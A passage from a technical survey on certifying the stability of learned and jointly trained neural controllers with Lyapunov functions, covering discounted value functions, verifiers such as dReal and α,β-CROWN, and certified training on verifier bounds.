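Many reinforcement learning algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates the policy's value function J. This looks like a ready-made V. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a value function in this role, arguing that J(x) equals the current cost plus J(x'), where x' is the next state. J would then fall by exactly the current cost at every step. But this equation holds only without a discount factor, and their costs were discounted. (Their certificate doesn't depend on the argument, because the grid check tests the decrease directly.)

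With a discount factor γ below 1, the value function satisfies the Bellman equation

J(x) = cost + γJ(x'),

and rearranging it gives

J(x') − J(x) = (1 − γ)J(x') − cost.

The term (1 − γ)J(x') is a weighted average of the costs from the next step onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ per step and add up to 1. J therefore falls only if the current cost is higher than this average, and rises if the current cost is lower.

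J can rise even in a stable system, such as the earlier map from (x1, x2) to (0.5 x1 + 2 x2, 0.5 x2). If the cost is the squared distance from the target and γ = 0.9, J rises from 10.76 to 10.85 on the first step from (0, 1), because the current cost of 1 is below the discounted average of the later costs, 1.085. With the same cost and γ = 0.99, J falls from every state except the target.

### A stable policy that fails the test

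Discounting can also make the optimal policy itself unstable. Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, studied how its stability depends on γ. Their general result for nonlinear plants is semiglobal practical stability, which means that the optimal policy brings the system as close to the target as desired from any bounded set of starting states if γ is close enough to 1.

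One of their examples is the plant x' = 2x + u with cost x² + u². The optimal value function has the form J = px². Minimizing x² + u² + γp(2x + u)² over u gives

u = −2γpx/(1 + γp) and x' = 2x/(1 + γp),

so the closed loop is stable exactly when γp > 1. Substituting this u back into the Bellman equation gives p = 1 + 4γp/(1 + γp). At the stability limit γp = 1, so p = 3 and γ = 1/3. Since γp grows with γ, the optimal policy is stable exactly when γ exceeds 1/3.

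| γ | p | x'/x | Change in J from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 1.38 | +2.03 |
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 0.72 | −1.72 |
| 0.8 | 4.06 | 0.47 | −3.16 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.38 | −3.62 |

At γ = 0.2, the optimal policy lets the state grow by 38 percent per step. The cost nearly doubles at each step, but the discount divides its weight by five. De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) note in *Discounted LQR* that the standard conditions on a linear plant and its cost do not in general guarantee a stable optimal policy when the discount factor is small.

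Postoyan and colleagues also give a matrix-inequality test that looks for a Lyapunov function made of J plus another quadratic term. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) report in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* that the test certifies the example only for γ above 0.8090. It misses the policies for γ between 1/3 and 0.8090, which are also stable. J itself is a Lyapunov function for all of them, because in one dimension px² decreases whenever the state moves closer to the target.

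A short calculation reproduces the number. In this example the test does best as the added quadratic term shrinks to zero. Solving the Bellman equation for J(x') shows that the change in J is ((1 − γ)J(x) − cost)/γ, which is at most ((1 − γ)/γ)J(x) − cost. Now replace J(x) with the undiscounted value 4.236x², which is never smaller, and replace the cost with x², which ignores the cost of the input. The resulting bound is negative only if γ > 4.236/5.236 = 0.8090. Each step is valid but gives something away. At γ = 0.5 and x = 1, J falls by 1.72, while the bound would allow it to rise by 3.24. (Long and colleagues reduce the gap with certificates that look several steps ahead.)

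### Other obstacles

Even with no discounting, a trained policy may not hold the system exactly at the target. A Lyapunov function for the target requires the target to be an equilibrium, and a small error in the policy's output there can stop it from being one. Suppose the next state is x' = 2x + u and the policy is u = −1.5x + 0.01. The state then settles at 0.02, so no V can prove convergence to 0. Long and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning policies often converge to a neighbourhood of the target rather than to the target, and they exclude a small ball around it from their checks. Yin and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping all the network's biases at zero during training, which makes the output at the target zero. Their theorem also covers equilibria elsewhere, so an engineer can certify the true resting point if there is one. A policy that switches between extreme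 inputs may have none. Perkins and Barto found it extremely difficult to bring the pendulum into a small goal set by switching between full torque in the two directions, so they added the LQR controller.

Some tasks require the system to move away from the target before reaching it. A pendulum with limited torque swings partway up and falls back several times, so its distance from upright rises repeatedly and a simple quadratic V cannot cover the whole motion. A suitable V still exists if the policy is stable, but it has to decrease even while the pendulum swings away from upright. Long and colleagues note that earlier methods typically verified only small neighbourhoods of the upright position on this task. Perkins and Barto could use energy as V because they designed their controllers around it, but it did not work for the faster policies that their other agents learned.

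Steep policies make verification harder even if V is valid. In the grid check, steepness increases the required margin, and if a policy jumps between two inputs, L_π is infinite and no grid is fine enough. Bound propagation gives looser bounds on a box that contains the jump, because they have to allow for both inputs at every state in the box. Steep first-layer weights also make the test of Yin and colleagues harder to pass, because the same region of states then produces a wider range of inputs to each tanh unit and a lower α. An ordinary reinforcement learning objective doesn't penalize steepness unless the designer adds a term for it, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did by including the margin in the policy's loss.

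The critic is an estimate of J, and its errors matter most near the target. In the example above with γ = 0.5, J falls by 1.72x² per step. If the critic can be wrong by 0.01 at each of the states before and after a step, its decrease is certain only where 1.72x² exceeds 0.02, or |x| > 0.11. Long and colleagues point out that a learned value function may not be zero at the target, so they subtract its value there before using it. The critic may also describe a different policy from the deployed one, since many algorithms add random noise to the inputs during training and remove it afterwards.

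Finally, the policy may simply be unstable in part of the region, because its training minimized expected cost and never required convergence from every state. Long and colleagues trained one policy for swinging up a pole on a cart with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and it failed to stabilize the system from some starting states. (Some methods add a stability term to the training objective.)

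### Policies learned by imitation

Imitation learning fits a network to the inputs that an expert chose, so it has no discounted objective and usually no critic. This removes two of the obstacles, but also the value function as a starting point for V. A discount can still matter indirectly, because a clone of the optimal policy for γ = 0.2 copies that policy's instability.

A cloned policy can still miss the target by a small offset, reproduce the expert's swings or abrupt switches, and behave badly in states that the demonstrations never visited. It is trained to match the expert on the recorded states, which doesn't guarantee convergence from other states.

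If the expert has a known Lyapunov function, however, that function may also certify the clone. For x' = 2x + u, the expert u = −1.5x halves the state at each step, and V = x² certifies it. V also decreases under a clone whose error is smaller than 0.5|x|. If the error is at most 0.01, V therefore decreases wherever |x| > 0.02, provided the error bound holds over the whole region and not only at the demonstrated states.

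## The first jointly trained controllers and certificates

Joint training can avoid some of the obstacles to certifying a trained policy, because it can change the policy as well as the certificate. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020, first appeared at a conference in 2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a neural Lyapunov function V together with a controller and used a solver to check the Lyapunov conditions over a whole region. Their controllers were almost always linear. Neural controllers followed in 2021, and a method for general discrete-time plants in 2023.

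### The Lyapunov risk

Chang and colleagues work in continuous time, where V changes at the rate ∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)). They train on a loss called the Lyapunov risk, computed from N sampled states:

L = (1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(x_i)) + max(0, ∇V(x_i) · f(x_i, u(x_i)))] + V(0)²

The first term penalizes negative values of V, the second penalizes states from which V rises, and the third penalizes a nonzero V at the target. Every true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so does the useless function that is zero everywhere. To enlarge the certified region, Chang and colleagues add the average of ‖x_i‖ − αV(x_i), which rewards a large V at the sampled states.

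The Lyapunov function V is a network of tanh units, because the decrease condition requires V to have a gradient at every state. Its parameters start at random values, but the controller starts as the LQR solution, because a good controller is hard to find by gradient descent from random parameters.

Once the risk is low, the SMT solver dReal searches outside a small ball around the target for a state where V ≤ 0 or where V fails to decrease. The result is reliable if dReal finds no such state, but a state it returns may violate only a slightly stricter version of the conditions. These false alarms are harmless because the returned state is just added to the training samples. Training and search alternate until dReal finds nothing. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), a method for plants with varying parameters, still begins with counterexample-guided joint training.

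Chang and colleagues tested their method on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle with two states each, a two-link arm with four, and a hovering ducted fan with six. Training times, apparently in seconds, ranged from 25.5 for the pendulum to 6,000 for the arm. dReal took another 0.6 for the pendulum and 458 for the arm. For the fan and the arm, they relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those two results are weaker than the pendulum's.

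Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300 to 600 percent larger than those of LQR. On the pendulum, their V satisfies the conditions on a disc of radius 6, apart from the small ball, and the certified region is a sublevel set inside that disc. The LQR's region is an ellipse 6 long and 0.1 wide, and the sum-of-squares region is an ellipse 1.75 long and 1.2 wide. The sum-of-squares baseline is hard to interpret because they write that its V passed dReal's check but also show trajectories escaping from its region, which a valid V would prevent.

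### What a violation changes in each network

Suppose V does not decrease between a state x and the next state, x'. A gradient step on V's parameters lowers V at x' relative to V at x. A gradient step on the controller's parameters changes the input so that the system moves to a next state where the current V is lower.

The earlier map with an input shows both effects. Its next state is (0.5 x1 + 2 x2 + u, 0.5 x2). Let V = x1² + p x2² and u = −k x2, starting from p = 1 and k = 0. At the state (0, 1), V changes by (2 − k)² − 0.75p, which is 3.25 at the start. The derivative of this violation is −0.75 with respect to p and −4 with respect to k. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, stopping as soon as V falls from (0, 1), gives these results:

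| Parameters that training may change | Steps needed | Does V then fall from every nonzero state? |
|---|---|---|
| p (V only) | 58 | No |
| k (controller only) | 4 | No |
| p and k | 4 | Yes |

The step counts depend on the step size and on how V and the controller are parameterized, but the example shows why training the controller too helps. With k fixed at 0, p would have to exceed 7.1 before V fell everywhere. When both can change, k reaches 1.18 and p reaches 1.3 after four steps. At that k, p only has to exceed about 1.2.

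Where the controller's output is clipped at an input limit, its gradient is zero, so training changes only the Lyapunov function V. The gradient also depends on the current V, so a badly shaped V can make training worsen a working controller.

### Training on the worst violation

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, trained neural controllers and replaced dReal with a mixed-integer program. They first fitted a network to simulated data from the plant. This network, the controller and V all use leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. V also includes a weighted sum of absolute distances from the target, because a piecewise-linear network alone would usually be linear near the target and therefore negative on one side of it.

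With all three networks piecewise linear, the violation

V(x') − V(x) + ε₂V(x)

is piecewise linear in x too. Here ε₂ > 0 sets the fraction by which V must fall at each step. The solver can therefore find the largest violation in the whole box, up to its numerical tolerance. A second program finds the largest violation of the condition that V is positive. If both maxima are zero, the conditions hold throughout the box.

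Dai and colleagues tried two ways of training on these results. The first adds the solver's counterexamples to a growing training set, as in the 2019 method. The second reduces the worst violation directly. Once the solver has found the maximum, they fix each on-off variable at its optimal value and keep only the active constraints, which leaves a system of linear equations As = b. The worst violation is then c·A⁻¹b + d, where A, b, c and d depend on the parameters of V and the controller. Differentiating this expression gives the gradient for both networks. The solver runs again after each step, because a different state may now have the worst violation.

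| System | States | Units to encode | Growing training set | Descent on the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 46 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 72 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | 116 | No result in 5 days | 65.7 hours |

The unit counts are calculated from the published network sizes, with V counted twice because the program evaluates it at both x and x'. The times are averages for relatively small boxes, and the first average for the planar quadrotor excludes two runs that timed out after six hours. Larger boxes took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the planar quadrotor. Dai and colleagues suspect that training on the growing set fails for the full quadrotor because it overfits to too few counterexamples in 12 dimensions.

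The worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of on-off variables, so the networks had to be small. The pendulum's controller, for example, had two layers of two units. A small plant model also limits accuracy. The full quadrotor's model had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for the other two systems. When Dai and colleagues simulated the original equations, V sometimes rose along the full quadrotor's trajectories, although the quadrotor always reached its target. Their certificate applies to the network model, and the proof does not account for that model's error.

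*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) works in continuous time and uses a margin to account for model error. If the Lyapunov function V falls at a rate of at least β along trajectories of the learned model, and M bounds the size of V's gradient, then a model error below β/M cannot make V rise on the real plant. The theorem shows that a sufficiently accurate network exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

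### Checking the original equations cell by cell

In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) keep the plant's original equations, with a time step of 0.05 seconds. On each cell of the box, they bound the next state between two linear functions, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do. When the mixed-integer program finds a violation within these bounds, the algorithm tests that state on the original equations. It adds the state to the training data if the violation is real, and otherwise splits the cell to tighten the bounds.

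For sin θ on an interval 0.1 wide, bounds that use only the maximum slope are up to 0.2 apart. A chord on one side and a tangent on the other are about 0.001 apart, because they also use the curve's shape. Wu and colleagues use chord and tangent bounds where they can.

Their stability condition leaves out a small cube around the target, where every coordinate is smaller than ε in absolute value. Outside the cube, V must be positive and fall by more than a fixed amount ζ at each step. A trajectory that starts at x in the certified region therefore reaches the cube within V(x)/ζ steps, rounded up. It may leave again, but Wu and colleagues prove that it then stays in a sublevel set whose level is proportional to ε, if ε is small enough and the controller's output at the target is close to the equilibrium input. For a fixed ε, this proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of the target.

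Projected gradient descent first searches for violations, which reduces the number of solver calls. It takes gradient steps from random states and clips the results to the box. Any violations found are added to the training data. The solver runs only after a fixed number of training updates, and its counterexamples stay in the training data permanently. After a failed check, the solver can recheck only the failed cells until they pass, then check the whole box again.

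Without the gradient search, average training time on the pendulum rose from 8 seconds to more than 300. On path tracking, it rose from 10–14 seconds (depending on the initial controller) to more than 550 seconds, and only one run in ten succeeded. Replacing the mixed-integer program with dReal gave similar results on the pendulum, in 6 seconds, but no dReal run succeeded within two hours on the cartpole, a cart that balances a pole. The gradient search can also miss violations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that removing individual violations does not make the final proof easy.

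Wu and colleagues compared the average area of the certified region over ten runs, counting failed runs as zero:

| Method | Pendulum area | Successful runs | Path-tracking area | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with the cell-by-cell check | 61 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| The 2019 method | 13 | 2 | 1.4 | 8 |
| The 2022 method with a learned plant model | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| LQR | 14 | – | 1.0 | – |
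| Sum of squares | 6 | – | 1.8 | – |

The 2019 method's pendulum average of 13 counts failed runs as zero. Its two successful runs averaged about 65, similar to the new method's 61, so the new method's advantage on this system was mainly that it succeeded more often. The 2019 method was also limited to a smaller region, because its V had to satisfy the conditions only on a disc of area 113, while the new method used a box of area 576.

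On the cartpole, which has four states, all runs succeeded within 1.6 hours, and none of the baselines produced a proof. The average certified volume was 0.021 in a box of volume 16, or about 0.13 percent.

### A better controller or a better V

The methods in these comparisons differ in their controllers, families of V, checked regions and verifiers. A direct test would train the same V with the same verifier twice, once with the initial controller fixed and once with it free. Wu and colleagues train V for the fixed initial controller before freeing the controller, but they do not report the certified region at that stage. Chang and colleagues compare the regions for the initial LQR controller and two jointly trained ones, but V changes along with the controller.

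The continuous-time pendulum results say little about the controller, because a suitable linear controller already stabilizes this pendulum from every state. Yang and colleagues note that the earlier pendulum experiments allowed a torque of up to 8.15 times mgl, the largest torque that gravity exerts. Suppose the controller is u = −k₁θ − k₂θ̇, clipped at this limit, with k₁ > mgl and k₂ ≥ 0. The LQR has gains of this kind. Let s(θ) be the value of k₁θ after clipping, and define

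E = ½ml²θ̇² + ∫₀^θ (s(φ) − mgl sin φ) dφ.

E is zero when the pendulum is upright and at rest, and positive in every other state. Friction makes E fall whenever the pendulum moves, and the pendulum can stay at rest only when upright. It therefore converges to the upright position from every state.

The LQR's thin ellipse in the 2019 comparison therefore comes from its quadratic V, not from a weak controller. Joint training can still find a controller that is easier to certify, as in the example with p and k, but it cannot stabilize more states. A better V can also enlarge the certified region without changing the controller, as Richards and colleagues showed with a fixed LQR.

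Dai and colleagues provide better evidence for the controller's contribution. They simulated the planar quadrotor from 10,000 random starting states, using its original equations. The neural controller reached the target from 9,996 of them, including all 8,078 from which the LQR succeeded. The simulations do not use V, so the gain comes entirely from the controller. Where the LQR failed, its commands exceeded the thrust limits, and raising the limits let it recover from many of these states. The neural controller's training took the limits into account. Another training method that did so might do as well, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of joint training.

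### Later corrections

Yang and colleagues report errors and reproducibility problems with the 2019 method on systems with more than two dimensions. Wu and colleagues had also failed to make it work on larger systems. In one cartpole run, dReal completed 167 checks in two hours without reaching a proof. On PVTOL, a six-state model of an aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, dReal completed 394 checks in 24 hours, again without a proof.

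Wu and colleagues had reported success with their method on PVTOL, after an average of 13 hours of training. Yang and colleagues found a mistake in the code. The check was supposed to leave out only the small cube where all six coordinates are below 0.1 in absolute value, but it left out every state where any one of them is. It therefore covered only 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, of the box.

The gap was probably much larger inside the certified region, which lies close to the target and had a reported volume of 0.011. A cube of that volume extends about 0.24 from the target in each direction, and the faulty check would cover only about 4 percent of the cube. Wu and colleagues corrected the code in December 2023, but Yang and colleagues could not get the corrected version to finish training on PVTOL.

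Results were better on the other three systems. Yang and colleagues ran their own verifier on models trained with Wu and colleagues' code. The verifier took 129 seconds on the cartpole, compared with 448 for the original check. On the pendulum and path tracking, it also certified larger regions for the same models, because it requires V to decrease only inside the certified region.

Yang and colleagues also object that trajectories may leave the earlier certified regions. This applies to Dai and colleagues' method, which sets ρ to the smallest value of V on the boundary of the box, because a discrete step can jump over that boundary. Chang and colleagues' method does not have this problem because its trajectories are continuous. Wu and colleagues explain the problem themselves and avoid it by choosing ρ using a band around the box, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do.

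## Proving decrease only inside the certified region

The joint training methods described so far require V to decrease throughout the region of interest, which is a box, but they certify only a sublevel set inside it. Requiring decrease in the rest of the box makes training and verification harder without certifying any more states. In 2024, Yang and colleagues removed the requirement outside the certified region. They also let that region extend along the sides of the box, whereas the earlier methods stop expanding it as soon as it touches a side.

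### One condition for the whole box

Let x' be the next state after x, and let κ, between 0 and 1, be the fraction by which V must fall at each step. The new condition is that at least one of two statements holds at every state x in the box B:

- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x' is in B;
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

The certified region S is again the set of states in B with V(x) < ρ. The second statement is false in S, so the first must be true, which means that x' is in B and V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ. Therefore x' is also in S, and no trajectory can leave S. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so it shrinks to zero and the state converges to the target. With κ = 0.1, V at least halves every seven steps.

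Parts of this idea are older. Wu and colleagues had defined their certified region as a sublevel set that lies within the box and whose next states stay in the box, though they still required decrease everywhere. Dai and Permenter's polynomial proofs exempt states with V(x) ≥ ρ from the decrease condition, and the grid check of Berkenkamp and colleagues covers only a sublevel set. Neural network verifiers work on boxes and cannot take a sublevel set as their input region, so Yang and colleagues combined the two relaxations in a form that these verifiers can check.

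### What the earlier condition loses

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the two-dimensional plant x' = x + 0.1u. The controller is u = −x, V is the squared distance from the target, B is the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and κ = 0.1. Each step multiplies the state by 0.9 and V by 0.81, so V falls fast enough everywhere and no state leaves the square.

The earlier approach sets ρ to the smallest value of V on the boundary of the square. V is smallest at the middle of each side, where it equals 1, so the certified region is a disc of radius 1 and area 3.14. Under the new condition, ρ can exceed 2, the value of V at the corners, so the certified region is the whole square, with area 4. For the same plant with six coordinates, the difference is much larger, because a ball that just fits inside a six-dimensional cube fills only 8 percent of it.

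V decreases everywhere in that example. The earlier condition causes more trouble when the box includes states from which the system cannot recover. Consider the scalar plant x' = 2x + u with u between −1 and 1, and let B be the interval from −2 to 2. When |x| ≥ 1, no allowed input can bring the state closer to the target, so V = x² fails the earlier condition on this box with any controller. Under the new condition with κ = 0.1, the controller u = −1.5x, clipped at the input limits, passes for ρ = 0.9. This certifies every state with |x| below 0.949, compared with a true limit of 1.

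In one dimension, a designer could get the same result by shrinking the box. In higher dimensions, shrinking the box gives a much smaller certified region. Suppose V is the squared distance and decreases only inside a ball of radius 1. The earlier approach needs a box that fits inside this ball, and then certifies only a smaller ball that fits inside the box. At best, the smaller ball has half the area of the original in two dimensions and 1/216 of its volume in six.

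### Checking the condition and finding ρ

The tutorial by Li and colleagues explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN handles combinations of "and" and "or". It splits the condition into separate claims of the form "this inequality holds, or V(x) ≥ ρ". One claim covers the decrease in V, and two more per coordinate cover the box's lower and upper bounds on the next state. A plant with six state coordinates therefore gives 13 claims.

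For each claim, a small box passes if the bounds prove one of the two alternatives throughout it. Boxes that straddle the edge of S may have to be split. In the scalar example with ρ = 0.9, neither alternative holds on the whole interval from 0.94 to 0.96, because V is below ρ at the lower end and the decrease is too small at the upper end. If the interval is split at 0.95, V falls fast enough throughout the lower half and is at least ρ throughout the upper half.

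The verifier must still check the part of B outside S to show that V(x) ≥ ρ there. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a box that is not much larger than S. They also changed the splitting rule to favour cuts through the target, where the required inequality holds with almost no margin.

To find the largest ρ that passes, they start from an estimate. If it passes, they multiply it by a fixed factor until a check fails; otherwise, they divide it by that factor until a check passes. They then bisect between the highest passing value and the lowest failing one. This works because lowering ρ only exempts more states, so a V that satisfies the condition for one ρ also satisfies it for every smaller one. A check can also fail because the verifier runs out of time, in which case the final ρ may be lower than necessary.

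Li and colleagues extend the condition to continuous time, where a trajectory can leave the box only by crossing a side. Instead of constraining the next state, they require that the velocity not point outward wherever S meets a side of the box. They prove the decrease only outside a small sublevel set around the target, so the guarantee is that trajectories enter this set in finite time.

They also give a version for disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most v to V at each step, the new value of V is at most (1 − κ)V(x) + v, and trajectories stay in S as long as v ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1, trajectories stay in S even if disturbances add as much as 0.1ρ to V at each step, although the state may never settle exactly at the target.

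### Training for the new condition

Yang and colleagues design the policy and V so that some of the conditions in the proof hold by construction. The policy takes the network's output, subtracts its value at the target, adds the input that holds the plant there, and clips the result to the input limits. The target is therefore an equilibrium whatever the network's parameters. V is either the network described earlier or a quadratic function with trainable coefficients, and both forms are zero at the target and positive elsewhere.

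The main term in the loss measures how badly a state violates the condition. Write F(x) = V(x') − (1 − κ)V(x), which is positive where V falls too little, and let H(x') be the total distance by which the coordinates of x' overshoot the box. The violation is

max(0, min(max(0, F(x)) + c₀H(x'), ρ − V(x))),

where the constant c₀ > 0 sets the weight on leaving the box. Outside S, ρ − V(x) is zero or negative, so the violation is zero however V behaves there.

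Inside S, the inner minimum selects the smaller of the violation F and the gap ρ − V. A gradient step therefore either reduces the violation or raises V at that state, which pushes the state out of S. The scalar example shows both cases if ρ is set too high, at 1. At x = 0.96, F is 0.017 and ρ − V is 0.078, so training reduces the violation. At x = 0.99, F is 0.078 and ρ − V is 0.020, so training raises V instead.

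This term alone would allow S to shrink to almost nothing, as Shi and colleagues point out for the same condition. A second term counteracts this by pulling chosen states x_i into S:

Σ max(0, V(x_i)/ρ − 1).

These states should surround the target so that S grows in all directions, but states scattered irregularly over the box could pull the shape of S in conflicting directions. Yang and colleagues first take the states from a single level set of the LQR's Lyapunov function. Once S has reached a reasonable size, they can take states just outside it instead.

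The third term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the trainable parameters. Smaller weights tend to make the networks less steep, which gives the verifier tighter bounds. The penalty is only an indirect aid, because training never computes those bounds. (When the controller sees only partial measurements, a fourth term trains an observer.)

Each round of training uses two gradient searches. The first moves sampled points along the boundary of the box to find the minimum of V there, and sets ρ to this minimum times a factor γ > 1. With γ = 1, the region would stop where it first touches the boundary, as in the earlier methods. In the two-dimensional example, γ must exceed 2 for S to fill the square. The second search moves random states inside the box toward larger violations and adds them to the training set. The optimizer then updates V and the controller on all the states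 collected so far. Training begins with a small box and gradually enlarges it.

The earlier methods call a verifier during training, but Yang and colleagues wait until training is over. They may then need several checks, because they bisect on ρ. If the gradient search misses a violation, the certificate remains sound because the final check covers the whole box.

### Results from 2024

The first experiment, described in the previous section, re-verified Wu and colleagues' trained models. The enlarged regions for the pendulum and path tracking ran along the sides of the box. Wu and colleagues' method trains V to decrease over nearly the whole box, so the extra area probably comes from the higher ρ, not from the exemption for states outside S.

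| Pretrained model | States | New condition, bound propagation | Earlier condition, mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 129 s | 448 s |
| PVTOL aircraft | 6 | 217 s | 1,935 s |

On the pendulum, the new verifier was slower because starting the program took most of its time. It did better on systems with more states, running 3.5 times as fast as the old verifier on the cartpole and 8.9 times as fast on the aircraft. Because of the coding mistake, both verifiers checked an incomplete region for the aircraft, so those times compare only speed. The comparison changed both the condition and the verifier, so it doesn't show how much time each change saved.

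Yang and colleagues then trained their own models. The verification times below are theirs. Shi and colleagues later measured the certified volumes and got the training times by running the released code.

| System | Form of V | Certified volume | Share of the box | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Network | 239 | 41% | 8.4 min | 33 s |
| Path tracking | Network | 18.3 | 51% | 12.4 min | 39 s |
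| Planar quadrotor | Quadratic | 3.29 | 0.12% | 8.1 min | 1.1 h |

Shi and colleagues report that the regions for Wu and colleagues' models have volumes of 53 on the pendulum and 14.4 on path tracking. Training with the new loss therefore enlarged the region by a factor of about 4.5 on the pendulum but only 1.3 on path tracking. Yang and colleagues' regions also contain those of the older continuous-time methods, but smaller regions of interest again put the older methods at a disadvantage.

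These pendulum results were obtained with the same generous torque limit as the earlier experiments. With the limit reduced to 1.02 times mgl, just above the largest torque gravity exerts, the certified area was still 187. Quadratic functions also produced certificates under the tighter limits on both two-state systems. Yang and colleagues note that quadratic functions are often easier to train, though networks can represent more shapes.

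The clearest evidence for the new condition comes from a six-state quadrotor that must hover at a fixed point. When Yang and colleagues trained with the earlier condition on the same box, the gradient search always found violations, so they never had a candidate worth verifying. With the new condition, they obtained a controller with two layers of eight units and verified it in 1.1 hours. In the two-dimensional slices they plot, its certified region is larger than that of a clipped LQR controller with its own quadratic V.

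The certified region fills only 0.12 percent of the box, which helps explain why the earlier condition failed, since it also required V to decrease in the other 99.88 percent. The region looks less small when measured by width, because a box about a third as wide in every direction would have the same volume. The experiment doesn't rule out that the earlier condition might have worked on a small enough box, but that approach would then have certified an even smaller region.

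For the quadrotor, verification took about eight times as long as training. Shi and colleagues have since cut verification time to under a minute, for a larger region, by changing how the networks are trained.

Checking a condition inside a sublevel set has also become a standard test for network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark, proposed by the developers of α,β-CROWN, that requires proofs of stability on random rings of states where V lies between two values. The benchmark replaces the planar quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network so that verifiers don't have to handle trigonometric functions. A proof therefore applies to the network model, not to the original equations. Ledesma Martin and Pauli still use the older two-step approach, proving decrease over the whole region before choosing a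 sublevel set inside it.

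## Training against the verifier's own bounds

Yang and colleagues' code trains the planar quadrotor's controller in about eight minutes, but proving it stable took them 1.1 hours. Since the proof succeeded, the controller and V must already have satisfied the stability condition when the verifier started, and the verifier spent that time tightening bounds. Training had reduced the violation at individual states, whereas the verifier computes an upper bound on the violation over whole boxes of states. These bounds can be very loose even when no state violates the condition.

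Shi and colleagues therefore train on the upper bounds themselves. They first posted the method in 2024 and published it at a conference in June 2026.

### Equal values, different bounds

Let g(x) be the violation at state x, so that the stability condition holds wherever g(x) ≤ 0. Suppose two units of a small network both compute ReLU(x), and the network combines them as

g(x) = −0.5 + a·ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(x).

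The two units cancel, so g is −0.5 everywhere and has no counterexample, whatever the weight a. But bound propagation replaces each unit separately with a line. On the box from −1 to 2, the upper line for the first unit is (2/3)(x + 1), and the best lower line for the second is (2/3)x. These lines are 2/3 apart, so the upper bound on g is −0.5 + 2a/3. If a is above 0.75, this bound is positive and the box fails verification.

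Splitting the box tightens the bounds. If the verifier halves the box at 0.5, both units are linear on the right half and cancel exactly. The left half still contains the kink at zero, but the lines there are only 1/3 apart. Each time the verifier halves the box containing the kink, the gap halves again.

| Weight a | g at every state | Upper bound on the whole box | Halvings until every box passes |
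|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 6.17 | 4 |
| 100 | −0.5 | 66.2 | 8 |

Training on individual states cannot distinguish these four networks, because the derivative of g with respect to a is zero at every state. The upper bound's derivative with respect to a is 2/3, so gradient descent on the bound lowers a to 0.75, where the whole box passes without a split.

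Trained networks rarely contain exact copies of a unit, but large terms that partly cancel have the same effect. Eight halvings take little computation in one dimension. In six dimensions, a kink can cut through the box at an angle, and each round of halving all six sides multiplies the number of boxes along the kink by about 2⁵ = 32. Four rounds would leave about a million boxes along a single kink.

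### How the training works

Researchers had already used certified training, mostly to make image classifiers robust to small input changes, where each bound covers only a small neighbourhood of one image. A stability proof has to cover the whole region of interest, and a single bound over all of it would be far too loose to train on. Shi and colleagues instead divide the region into non-overlapping boxes and use them as the training data.

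They begin with a regular grid of roughly as many boxes as fit in one training batch, which holds 30,000. For each box, bound propagation gives an upper bound ḡ on the violation. Apart from a small margin, the loss is

average over boxes of [max(0, ḡ) + λ max(0, g(x*))] + region term,

where x* is the worst state that a short gradient search finds in the box.

The first term is the certified part, and an optimizer can reduce it because every step of bound propagation is differentiable. For a ReLU unit whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line has slope u/(u − l). The limits l and u depend on the weights in earlier layers, and the final bound depends on all the lines. Automatic differentiation can therefore compute how the bound changes with each parameter of the controller and V. Shi and colleagues find l and u with interval arithmetic, which is cruder but faster, and use linear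 bounds for the final result.

The second term is the usual attack on individual states, with ten gradient steps per box. It removes most real violations early, which leaves the certified term mainly to make the model provable. It also helps when some boxes still fail at the end of training, because further splitting can verify those boxes only if they contain no real violation. Its weight λ is only 10⁻⁴.

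As in Yang and colleagues' loss, the region term keeps the certified region from shrinking to almost nothing. Shi and colleagues fix the threshold ρ at 1 and draw random states from the region of interest. If V is below ρ at less than a target share of these states, the loss penalizes the states where V is too high. Their version needs no reference controller, whereas Yang and colleagues had to use an LQR solution to help choose suitable states. The target share is the only setting that Shi and colleagues adjust for each system. It is 60 to 90 percent for the two-state systems and 10 percent for the others.

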